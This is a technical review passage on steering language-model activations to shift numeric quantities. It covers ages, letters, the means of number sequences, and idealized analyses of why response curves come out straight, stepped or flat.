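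The researchers scored the match with an R² based on the distance from each point of the path they found to the nearest point of the curve-following path. For ages the score was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line. The search moved towards the curve, but the remaining squared distance was about half of the path's own variance. Other activations may produce nearly the same answers, in which case nothing in the search would favour the natural ones. For ages, the researchers also penalised states whose length strayed from a target that changes evenly from the length of the starting average to that of the final one, because the search could otherwise drift into unusually long states.

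### Letters of the alphabet

The letters task has the same design on a smaller scale. Each prompt names a starting letter and asks for the letter one or two places later, with answers from C to Z. There are 48 prompts for 24 answers, so each average is taken over two prompts. The table compares the two tasks.

| | Ages | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: | | |
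| – distance along the activation curve | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| – straight-line distance | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Energy, curve-following edit | 5.21 | 2.42 |
| Energy, straight-line edit | 13.49 | 6.95 |
| R² with the curve, reverse search | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| R² with the curve, straight line | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Letters gave better scores than ages on almost every measure. The reverse search came much closer to the curve, and straight-line distance better predicted how many places apart two letters were. The energy of the straight-line edit, 6.95, is no higher than a steady shift from one letter to another would produce, so it is weaker evidence of strange outputs than the figure for ages. The activation curve is harder to interpret, however, because 48 prompts give at most 47 principal components, so reducing the states to 64 dimensions discards none of the variation among them. The study found the same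 advantage for the curve with days of the week and months, where the values form a loop.

### From an age to a word

In the arithmetic problems, the model's answer is the same number that labels the averages. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this in a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected hidden states at layer 19 from sentences such as "They are 40 years old.", with ages from 1 to 99. They then added "They are" after the sentence and measured the probabilities the model gave to "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly". They did the same with 150 temperatures in Fahrenheit and words from "freezing" to "burning".

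They sorted the values into five to ten equal ranges, averaged the states in each, and placed five to ten points on the straight line between each average and the next. This gives a path of short straight segments, roughly intermediate between the two edits used for the sums. They then took each point's difference from the overall mean, within the components that explain 90 per cent of the variance, and added it to the state of a prompt near the middle of the range instead of replacing that state.

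Bhalla and colleagues report that the word probabilities changed "smoothly and predictably" along the route. This is a better kind of evidence than a repeated number, because the model has to convert the age into a description that the averaging did not use as a label. But they show the change only in plots. They give no figures for how far the probabilities moved, and they report no results for random pushes or for a single straight line from the youngest range to the oldest. Because only four words cover 99 ages, a smooth change in probability also can't show whether the model distinguishes 40 from 45.

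## The average of a number sequence inferred from the prompt

In each of the age problems, a good model should have put nearly all its probability on the one correct answer. Sarfati and colleagues chose a task in which the best prediction is a spread of numbers. They drew integers from a normal distribution (the bell curve), wrote them as a comma-separated list, such as "533,460,689,432", and had Llama 3.2 1B predict the next one. The list helps with this only by revealing the distribution, which is defined by its mean and standard deviation. The researchers then edited the model's activations to raise the mean and checked whether the standard deviation stayed the same, as it should have.

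### A whole distribution from one prediction

The researchers rounded the numbers and kept them between 0 and 999, the range in which Llama 3.2 has one token per integer. A single prediction therefore gives both the mean and the standard deviation.

This task tests proportional response more cleanly than the questions about Karl Popper or Zittau, because the numbers are random and the model can't fall back on a memorised answer or a familiar figure such as 7.5 billion. The researchers also know what the output should be at every point. If an edit takes the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 in proportion to its weight, the output should have a mean of 400 a quarter of the way along, 500 halfway and 600 at three quarters, with the same standard deviation throughout. Giving the unedited model sequences with those means shows how it normally responds in each case.

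The model starts by giving all the integers roughly equal probability, and after about 100 numbers its predictions settle close to the true bell curve. Most integers near the mean haven't appeared even once by then, so the numbers alone don't form a smooth curve. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model has a prior that favors normal distributions. But they also cite earlier work, which Sarfati co-wrote, in which language models behaved as if they placed a small bump around each number in the prompt and added up the bumps. That could produce something close to a bell curve without such a prior.

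If the activations hold the mean as a separate quantity, steering could slide the bell curve along the number line. If they hold something more like a representation of the whole distribution, mixing two of these representations might shrink one bell curve while another grows.

### The curve for means from 300 to 700

For sequences with a standard deviation of 100 and means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, the activations at a late layer form a smooth, strongly bent curve as the mean increases, when plotted on the main axes of variation. Sequences with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200 form a second curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Similar curves appear in other models with one token per integer, from the Llama, OLMo and LFM families.

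Right angles might suggest that the model stores the mean and the spread separately. The researchers tested a precise version of this idea,

c(μ, σ) ≈ c₀ + u(μ) + v(σ),

where c(μ, σ) is the average activation for sequences with mean μ and standard deviation σ, c₀ is the average for a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and u and v are the shifts along the two curves. If this held, the activation for a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 50 would be c₀ plus one shift from each curve. The real averages did not match these sums. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* (2026), an independent reproduction posted on the forum LessWrong, got the same result, with good agreement near c₀ and growing errors away from it. So the shift that changes only the mean when the standard deviation is 100 is not the right shift for other standard deviations, and there may be no fixed vector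 that means "raise the average and leave the rest alone".

### Four ways to raise the mean

The researchers started from sequences with a mean of 300 and tried to raise the model's predicted mean towards 700. Two of their edits use the average activations from the last layer. Only a normalisation and the output step follow that layer, so these edits test how the model encodes a finished prediction, much like the edits to ages at layer 28.

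The straight-line edit should give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 halfway between the averages for 300 and 700. Its output does reach a mean of 500, but by then the standard deviation is far above 100. The curve-following edit keeps the standard deviation much closer to 100 as the mean rises. As with ages, this is partly because the researchers used the average for 500 to fit the curve.

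The other two edits use probes. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the nine means apart. It scores an activation x against each mean by the product wᵢ · x, where wᵢ is the vector for that mean, and picks the mean with the highest score. Its accuracy was 87 per cent at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The single-direction edit shifts the activation along w₇₀₀ − w₃₀₀, scaled to length one. Despite the classifier's accuracy, this edit also moves the output's standard deviation far from 100.

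The last edit uses all nine vectors, which the researchers call linear field probes. Vectors for neighbouring means point in similar directions, and the direction changes gradually from 300 to 700. A probe that separates 300 from 350 gets worse at separating neighbouring means further along the range, so no single direction tracks the mean everywhere. For a target mean μ, the edit therefore pushes along its own direction,

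s(μ) = Σᵢ aᵢ(μ) · wᵢ,

where the weights aᵢ(μ) depend on how similar the probe vectors are to each other, after smoothing. The direction turns as the target rises.

| Edit | Mean of the output | Standard deviation of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the averages for 300 and 700 | Reaches 500 | Well above 100 at a mean of 500 |
| Curve through the nine averages | Rises along the range | Stays much closer to 100 |
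| Single probe direction | Rises | Moves far from 100 |
| Family of probes | Rises | Steady from about 300 to 500 only |

Sarfati and colleagues describe the widening but don't quantify it. They plot the standard deviation against the mean, which shows the path the output takes but not how far it moves with each step of the edit weight. Even for the curve-following edit, it therefore remains partly unclear whether the output moves in proportion to the edit weight, since the mean could rise quickly at first and slowly later while the standard deviation stayed at 100.

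### Where the family of probes stops working

The reproduction found the same pattern for all four edits, but its author had to guess how to build the last one because the paper doesn't fully specify the method. Antonin Peronnet, who repeated the experiment in a notebook for the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, also found some of the settings unclear.

The main gap is the length of the push, which a probe direction does not determine. The reproduction set the size of the push separately from how far the direction had turned from w₃₀₀ towards w₇₀₀, and chose it so that the complete edit was as long as the distance between the averages for 300 and 700. With this setting, the family of probes kept the spread fairly steady over part of the range, while a push of matching size along the single direction widened it.

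The two edits became identical at the end of the range, where the interpolated probe is w₇₀₀. In this version, the family of probes therefore has to lose its advantage as the target approaches 700, whatever the model's activations are. This may partly explain why the original edit kept the spread only between about 300 and 500. An edit made of shorter steps, each starting from the activation the last step produced, wouldn't have to end at the same place as the single push, though nobody seems to have tried it here.

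Sarfati and colleagues report that they can compute the probe for an intermediate mean, such as 350, from the probes on either side. In the reproduction described in *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, the computed probes were much less similar to the trained ones than Sarfati and colleagues report, even with the original code. The steering still worked, so it probably doesn't need very exact interpolation.

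The number of directions the nine vectors span also depends on how researchers train the probes. In the original, it grows from layer to layer and then falls at the last layer. In the reproduction, which used a different optimisation algorithm to fit the same probes, it was small at every layer. The ridge penalty similarly affected the birth-year direction in Llama 2.

### The model's own route from 300 to 700

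The researchers also changed the mean without editing the model's internal representations. They gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to numbers with a mean of 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The mean of the model's predictions soon settled near 700. The spread of the predictions first grew and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value.

For comparison, they calculated the predictions of an ideal statistician who assumes that all the numbers come from one normal distribution. After n₁ numbers from the first part and n₂ from the second, with t = n₁ + n₂, the standard deviation of this statistician's predictions is about

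√(100² + 400² · n₁n₂/t²).

A hundred numbers after the switch, the statistician would predict a mean of 336 with a standard deviation of 152. The mean would take another 900 numbers to reach 500, with a standard deviation of 224. The model adjusts much faster, which suggests that it gives recent numbers more weight or allows for a change in the source. When the researchers switched back and forth several times, later transitions were quicker, and the activations took a more direct path between the two end points.

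These transitions complicate the idea that a straight-line edit produces unnatural activations. The fitted curve covers only sequences with a standard deviation of 100, so an activation off the curve could still be a natural one that represents a wider distribution. The model produces wide distributions without any edit when the evidence conflicts. Sarfati and colleagues don't report how close the edited activations come to those recorded during a transition. If they are close, the straight-line edit makes the model act as if it had just seen the numbers change, which is a side effect but not a malfunction.

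### What a smooth mean can hide

If a researcher had recorded only the mean of the output, the straight-line edit would have looked like a success, because the mean rises from 300 to 500. The table shows four distributions that would all pass this check. The figures are calculated for illustration, not measured from the model.

| Predicted distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a number from 400 to 600 |
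|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 500, as intended | 500 | 100 | 68% |
| Wider bell curve around 500 | 500 | 200 | 38% |
| Half the probability around 300, half around 700 | 500 | 224 | 16% |
| Equal probability for all integers from 0 to 999 | 499.5 | 289 | 20% |

The last row is the most worrying for this experiment. If a push erased everything the model had inferred about the list, the model would return to the roughly equal probabilities it had at the start of the prompt, and the mean would rise from 300 to about 500. None of the four edits pushes in a random direction, so the experiment has no baseline for this effect. Means above 500 are better evidence, because flattening the distribution can't move the mean past the middle of the scale.

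Recording the standard deviation as well shows that there is a problem, but not what kind. The second and third rows have similar standard deviations, although in the third the model almost never predicts the number its predictions are supposed to be centred on. Distinguishing the two cases requires the full set of probabilities.

The same question applies to Emneby and colleagues' birth-year swaps, where the best ridge direction cut the mean squared error of the expected decade from 13.7 to 7.1. If births were spread evenly over the ten decades, a model whose expected decade was always mid-century would have an error of 8.25. A swap that only flattened the probabilities could therefore have produced most of the improvement. Their edit is less likely than a long push to flatten the probabilities, because it uses positions taken from real prompts, but the spread of the predicted decades would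 show whether it did.

The effect of such distortion depends on the task. The number swaps in Qwen2.5 also moved representations off the curve, yet the model usually gave the predicted answer. That answer depended only on which of two numbers was larger, so the model could have become much less certain about the size of the number without changing its choice. In the sequence task, the uncertainty is part of the answer, so the same kind of edit causes an error.

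## What makes a response curve straight, stepped or flat

Sarfati and colleagues used number sequences for which the correct prediction was a broad bell curve. In most of the other experiments, such as the one on Karl Popper's birth year, the model probably puts nearly all its probability on a few answers. This difference alone can make the same internal shift produce a straight response curve in the first case and a stepped one in the second. The curve's shape also depends on how the network rescales its vectors, how later layers react to an edit, and which tokens the model uses to write numbers.

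### An idealized edit

The derivation in this part is this reference's own idealization, not a result from any experiment. Suppose the model chooses among candidate numbers v, each a single token, with probabilities p₀(v) before the edit. Suppose also that an edit of weight α adds αcv to the logit of each candidate, where c is a positive constant, so larger numbers gain more. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The edited probabilities are therefore

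p(v) = p₀(v) · exp(αcv) / Σ_w p₀(w) · exp(αcw).

The logarithm of p(v) changes at the rate c(v − mean) as α grows. Multiplying by v · p(v) and adding up over all candidates gives the rate at which the mean changes:

d(mean)/dα = c · Var(v).

Here Var(v) is the variance of the model's prediction at the current α. If the prediction is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the edit moves its centre by αcσ² without changing its variance, so the mean rises linearly with α until it nears the end of the available numbers.

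If the model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, as in the sequence task, moving the mean from 300 to 700 requires αc = 0.04, so each integer gains 0.04 in logit over the one below it. With a standard deviation of 10, the same αc would move the mean by only 4. The slope of a response curve therefore depends on how uncertain the model is, as well as on how it represents the quantity. This may partly explain why elevation was so easy to steer in Llama 2 although the hidden states predicted it poorly, since the same push moves the answer further when the model is uncertain about a town's elevation.

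The gain need not be proportional to v. If the edit adds αc·f(v), for any increasing function f, the mean changes at the rate c · Cov(v, f(v)), where Cov is the covariance between the numbers and their gains. That covariance is never negative, so the response is still monotonic, but it is rarely straight. For populations, f has to compress large values. With f(v) = v, an edit that raises the odds of 41,000 over 40,000 by a factor of 1.1 would raise the odds of one million over 40,000 by a factor of about 10⁴⁰, and the answer would jump to the largest number available. With a logarithmic f, the second factor is about 250,000, which is still large and makes the 250-fold jump in Zittau's population at the first step less surprising.

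### Two candidate years

Now suppose the model considers only two birth years, 1902 and 1929. The logit of 1902 starts 4 higher, and the edit closes this gap by 10 for each unit of α. The chance of 1929 is then

1 / (1 + exp(4 − 10α)).

| Edit weight α | Chance of 1929 | Written answer | Mean | Rate of change of the mean, years per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1902 | 1902.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 1902 | 1909.3 | 53 |
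| 0.4 | 50% | tie | 1915.5 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1929 | 1921.7 | 53 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 1929 | 1928.9 | 0.7 |

The shape of the response to this edit depends on the readout. The written answer jumps by 27 years at α = 0.4, much as Popper's birth year did along the sixth PLS component. The mean year follows an S-shaped curve and changes 14 times as fast at α = 0.4, where the two answers are equally likely, as at α = 0. The log-odds of 1929 are 10α − 4, so they rise in a straight line.

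### Numbers that never appear as answers

A third candidate, 1915, shows why edited answers skip some numbers. At any α, the written answer is the candidate v with the largest value of log p₀(v) + αcv. In the example c is 10/27, so 1915 gains about 4.8 logits on 1902 for each unit of α. If 1915 starts 1 logit behind 1902, it is the answer from α = 0.21 to α = 0.58, and 1929 is the answer after that. If it starts 3 logits behind, it doesn't pass 1902 until α = 0.62, but 1929 has been ahead of 1902 since α = 0.4. The model therefore never answers 1915, even though the edit moves steadily through the years.

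Under the same rule, frequent numerals could cause plateaus. If log p₀(v) is plotted against v and a string is stretched over the top of the points, only the numbers that touch the string ever become the written answer. If p₀ is a smooth bell curve, every number touches the string, and the answer rises one number at a time. If the training text makes a few numbers much more likely than their neighbours, the string touches only those, and each produces a plateau. One could test this on the plateaus in Llama 2 by fitting c to a single jump, predicting the other jumps from the unedited probabilities, and comparing the predictions with the observed jumps.

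Distant numbers also gain fastest. The year 2002 gains about 15 in logit by α = 0.4, enough to overtake 1902 even if it started out 2.7 million times less likely. Strong edits can therefore produce answers that the unedited model would almost never give.

Writing a year digit by digit also changes where the answer jumps. Suppose the probabilities are 40 per cent for 1902, 25 per cent for 1921, 20 per cent for 1925 and 15 per cent for 1928. A model with one token per year would write 1902. A model that writes one digit at a time, as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 do, would write 1921, because the decade digit 2 has a total probability of 60 per cent and the digit 0 has 40 per cent. The two models could therefore switch answers at different edit weights even if they assign the same probabilities to each year.

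### The same formula for words

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this exponential reweighting for words. In place of cv, each token z has a score M(z), which is its average log-probability after prompts that express a concept minus its average after prompts that do not. Adding α times the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups of prompts multiplies the probability of z by exp(αM(z)), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

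Their model is far simpler than a real language model. It has no layers between the edited vector and the output and has learned the training frequencies exactly. They divide the vocabulary into equal groups, one per concept, and restrict each context to tokens from a single concept. A token has one probability in contexts that share its concept and a lower one in all others. They acknowledge that the single-concept assumption is unrealistic, but argue that it isolates the effect of steering strength.

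The reweighting formula doesn't depend on the concept groups, so it also applies to numbers. For two bell curves centred on 300 and 700, both with a standard deviation of 100, the score is M(v) = 0.04v − 20. This is exactly linear in v, as in the idealized edit, and α = 1 moves the mean from 300 to 700. The formula also predicts that the standard deviation stays at 100 throughout the shift. It did not in Llama 3.2, so at least one assumption fails for that model. Perhaps the model's probabilities far from the mean fall off more slowly than those of a bell curve, which would widen any mixture.

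The theory's most distinctive prediction is that a token's probability can rise and then fall as α grows. It rises while the token's score is above the average score under the current prediction, and falls once that average, which keeps increasing, passes the token's score. On a number scale, each candidate's probability should therefore peak when the predicted mean reaches it. The exception is the token with the highest score, which would be 999 for integers from 0 to 999. Its probability keeps rising and approaches 1.

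For a whole concept, the combined probability of its tokens rises along an S-shaped curve. The log-odds of the concept rise at a rate equal to the gap between the average score inside the group and the average outside it. With two candidates the gap is constant and the S is exact. With many it changes as α grows, which stretches or squeezes the curve. (On one point the explanation in the paper contradicts its formula. The text has the probability of certain other concepts returning to its unsteered value at large α, but the formula takes it to zero.)

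They also proved that, near α = 0, the error in predicting ordinary text grows as

½ · Var(M) · α²,

averaged over contexts. The same variance that lets the answer move therefore sets the cost of moving it, and doubling a small edit quadruples the damage.

They steered 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, towards 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying, none of which was a quantity. The closest was mathematics, where steering made words such as "algebra" and "Pythagorean" more likely. The bump appeared across models and concepts. They plotted the tokens that were most likely at α = 200, so the rise for those tokens is unsurprising, and the fall after the peak is better evidence.

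The prediction of an S-shaped curve for whole concepts held up less well. The test used 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every edit weight, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false". The curve for evil in Gemma 3 1B had a dip because the judge had counted weakly related words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Fits were worse for edits in early layers, which matters for quantities because the edits to Llama 2 were made less than a third of the way through the network.

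### Pushes longer than the hidden state

Real transformers contain a step that their simplified model leaves out. Before each attention and MLP step, and again before the output, the network normalises the vector, which means roughly that it divides it by its length. Suppose an edit at right angles to the hidden state has s times its length. After normalisation, the component along the edit is

s / √(1 + s²).

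The pushed part of the hidden state has size 0.10 at s = 0.1, 0.45 at 0.5, 0.71 at 1, 0.89 at 2 and 0.97 at 4. It grows almost in proportion to s when s is small, but very little between s = 2 and s = 4. Meanwhile, the rest of the hidden state shrinks, to 45 per cent of its usual size at s = 2. The response can therefore level off while information that the answer needs fades. This loss of information may be why the taxi model lost so much accuracy at α = 2.

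Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as an edit grows, the logits approach those that the edit direction would produce on its own, whatever the prompt. Each later layer takes a normalised vector as input, so the total that the later layers add stays bounded, and the growing edit eventually outweighs it. In their measurements, the prediction error on ordinary text levelled off at large edit weights in both directions.

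A plateau could therefore reflect the edit direction and the output step rather than an upper limit in the model's representation of a quantity. A plateau can also occur because the top candidate already has nearly all the probability, and comparing logits can distinguish the two cases. Without normalisation, the top candidate's logit keeps rising relative to the others as α grows, whereas with normalisation the differences between logits stop changing.

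The proof assumes an edit at every token of the prompt, but Heinzerling and Inui edited at most four tokens, around the name. In that case, normalisation limits what attention can copy from the edited tokens, but the final token keeps its own information about the question, so the plateaus for Popper and Zittau could still depend on the prompt.

### Layers that absorb an edit

Later layers can also counteract a change. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), switching off one attention layer caused another to compensate, and late MLP layers tended to reduce support for the leading answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of such repair to normalisation, which divides the final vector by its size. If removing a component shortens that vector, dividing by the smaller size enlarges the logits that the remaining components produce and restores some of the lost support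 for the correct answer.

Both studies removed components instead of shifting a quantity by degrees. If later layers repaired every shift by cancelling a fixed share of it, the response curve would stay straight but become less steep. If they cancelled small shifts completely but did not cancel large ones, the curve would be flat at first and then jump.

Experiments on perturbed hidden states suggest something like a stepped curve. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) blended the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer, in varying proportions, and measured the change in output. The output hardly moved over wide stretches and changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Networks with random weights had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with more training and in larger models. Shifting the blend from one prompt to the other usually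 crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of individual units switched on or off.

Normalisation can't explain all of this. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated the hidden state towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed. Small rotations still had little effect, and the angle needed to produce a clear change depended on the direction. Plateaus are also more pronounced when there are more layers between the edit and the measurement. Later layers should therefore absorb more of an edit to a name a third of the way through Llama 2 than of an edit to an age at layer 28 of 32, or an edit to the last layer in the sequence task. Responses to the age and sequence edits were smoother, but the tasks and edits differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

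Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, interpret such plateaus as basins, regions that successive layers pull a hidden state towards to keep the text coherent. They found basins along steering directions, and they found edits that moved a hidden state from one basin to another. To change the language a model writes in, they adapted the strength of the push to carry the state across basins. This made words in the target language much more likely than a fixed strength did.

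They steered categories such as languages. Nobody seems to have mapped basins along a direction for birth years, so it is unknown whether each year has its own narrow basin or a whole period shares a wide one. Only a wide, shared basin would produce long plateaus.

### Neurons that respond in part of the range

A few neurons can turn a steady shift into a ramp with flat ends. For example, two neurons might read the same position x along a direction, with one outputting max(0, x − 2) and the other max(0, x − 3), and the next step might subtract the second output from the first. As an edit increases x from 0 in equal steps, the result stays at 0 until x = 2, rises to 1 at x = 3, and stays at 1 however far x goes.

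When many neurons have thresholds at different points, their ramps add up to a nearly smooth response. The comparison neurons in Qwen2.5, each of which covers part of the plane of number pairs, probably combine in this way. A response would be stepped where only a few such neurons matter, and flat beyond the range of values for which training had given the network any neurons. The thousands of unit switches within one stable region make it risky to attribute a jump in the answer to a single neuron without editing that neuron.

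### Log-odds, and where their straight line ends

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested how steering and prompt examples combine. They assume that the model represents a concept along one straight direction, nearly at right angles to the directions of other concepts. They treat the model's probability p of behaving according to the concept as a belief, which examples in the prompt update as evidence would and steering shifts as a change in prior belief would. With N examples and edit weight α, their formula is

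log(p / (1 − p)) = aα + b + γN^k.

The constant b reflects the model's initial leaning, a sets the strength of steering, and γ sets the strength of the examples. Because k is below 1, each further example counts for less. The two-candidate case is the same formula with a = 10, b = −4 and no examples. Adding examples changes the value of α at which the behaviour flips, but not how steeply it flips as α grows.

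In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes or no when asked whether it would say statements from five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The tests used up to 128 examples and 33 edit weights from −10 to 10. The formula's predictions for edit weights left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities. The correlation was about as high for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B. It was 0.96 in a three-label task where the model had to learn altered meanings for "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for personas that the model already tended towards.

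These are good fits for so few parameters, although most of the held-out edit weights lay between weights the researchers had used for fitting. The researchers also fitted averages over 100 prompts, and an average curve can be much less steep than the individual curves. Suppose each prompt's log-odds rise by 10 per unit of α, but the starting log-odds vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 4. The average probability would rise about 2.7 times less steeply than any one prompt's.

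The line was straight only for edit weights from about −3 to 3 for three personas, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that, the probability of the matching answer fell back towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. The matching answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model whose answer no longer depended on the prompt would score 0.5 on average, even if it always said yes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' limit for large edits would produce this fall, though Bigelow and colleagues do not test that explanation. Steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini.

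None of these behaviours is numeric. The nearest case is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which steered 14 models along directions for five moral concerns, such as care and fairness. It measured each model's expected rating on a questionnaire, which is the mean of the model's distribution over the rating scale. Of the 70 combinations of model and concern, 68 passed a filter for a straight response, which required an R² of at least 0.90 and a positive slope.

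The filter can let through curves that aren't straight. The mean in the two-candidate example, sampled at 11 equally spaced edit weights from 0 to 1, has an R² of 0.92 against a straight line, although the written answer jumps 27 years in the middle. Yu and colleagues also chose the best layer for each combination by its response to the edit, which favours orderly curves. Their result is solid evidence that ratings rise with the edit weight, but weaker evidence that they rise in proportion to it.

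Measuring at a single edit weight is even less informative. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Pinto, an independent researcher, argues that an effect measured at one strength can't show whether a response has become weaker or has only shifted along the strength axis. In the two-candidate example, suppose a second prompt starts with a gap of 6 instead of 4. At α = 0.5 the chance of 1929 is 73 per cent for the first prompt and 27 per cent for the second, so the second seems much harder to steer. At α = 1 the chances are 99.8 and 98.2 per cent, and the prompts look alike. The two curves have the same shape, but the second needs an α 0.2 higher to reach the same chance.

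### From the curve back to the internal code

The shape of a response curve depends on how the model represents the quantity, how certain the model is, which tokens it uses, and all the processing between the edit and the output. Most shapes could therefore come from either a graded internal quantity or a stored category such as "past" or "large".

| Recorded curve | How a graded quantity could produce it | How a stored category could produce it |
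|---|---|---|
| The written answer jumps once | One likely candidate overtakes another | The edit switches the category |
| The average over many prompts rises in a straight line | The prediction for each prompt moves steadily | The prompts switch at different edit weights |
| The answer doesn't change | The model is confident, or later layers absorb the edit | The edit is too small to switch the category |
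| The answer changes and then levels off | Normalisation limits the edit, or the numbers run out | The category has switched completely |

As the first row shows, a stepped answer doesn't count against a smooth internal variable. In the two-candidate example, a steady gain for later years produced a single jump. The second row shows why an average over prompts needs to be presented with the individual curves.

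Reversals are more informative, because an edit that favours larger numbers at every weight can't move either the mean or the written answer backwards as α grows. This holds whether the model writes each number as one token or, for numbers of equal length, digit by digit. The model's answer for Popper's birth year jumped forwards from 1619 to 1888 under a stronger push towards the past, so the edit can't have been favouring earlier years at every weight. Something else must have changed, perhaps how the model interpreted the question or the name.

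A researcher can narrow down the other cases by recording more than the answer. When the answer stays flat, the log-odds between neighbouring candidates show whether a rival is steadily gaining on it. When the answer jumps, the researcher can measure the hidden state's position along the fitted direction again, several layers after the edit. If that position rises smoothly as the shift grows, the step comes from the choice between tokens. If the position stays put and then jumps, the step comes from the intervening layers, as it would with a basin.

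A jump in the response to edits at a later layer doesn't rule out a smooth variable in an earlier one. When Qwen2.5 compares numbers, edits at layer 13 would have suggested a scale and edits after layer 15 a category, and both conclusions would have been correct for the layers edited.
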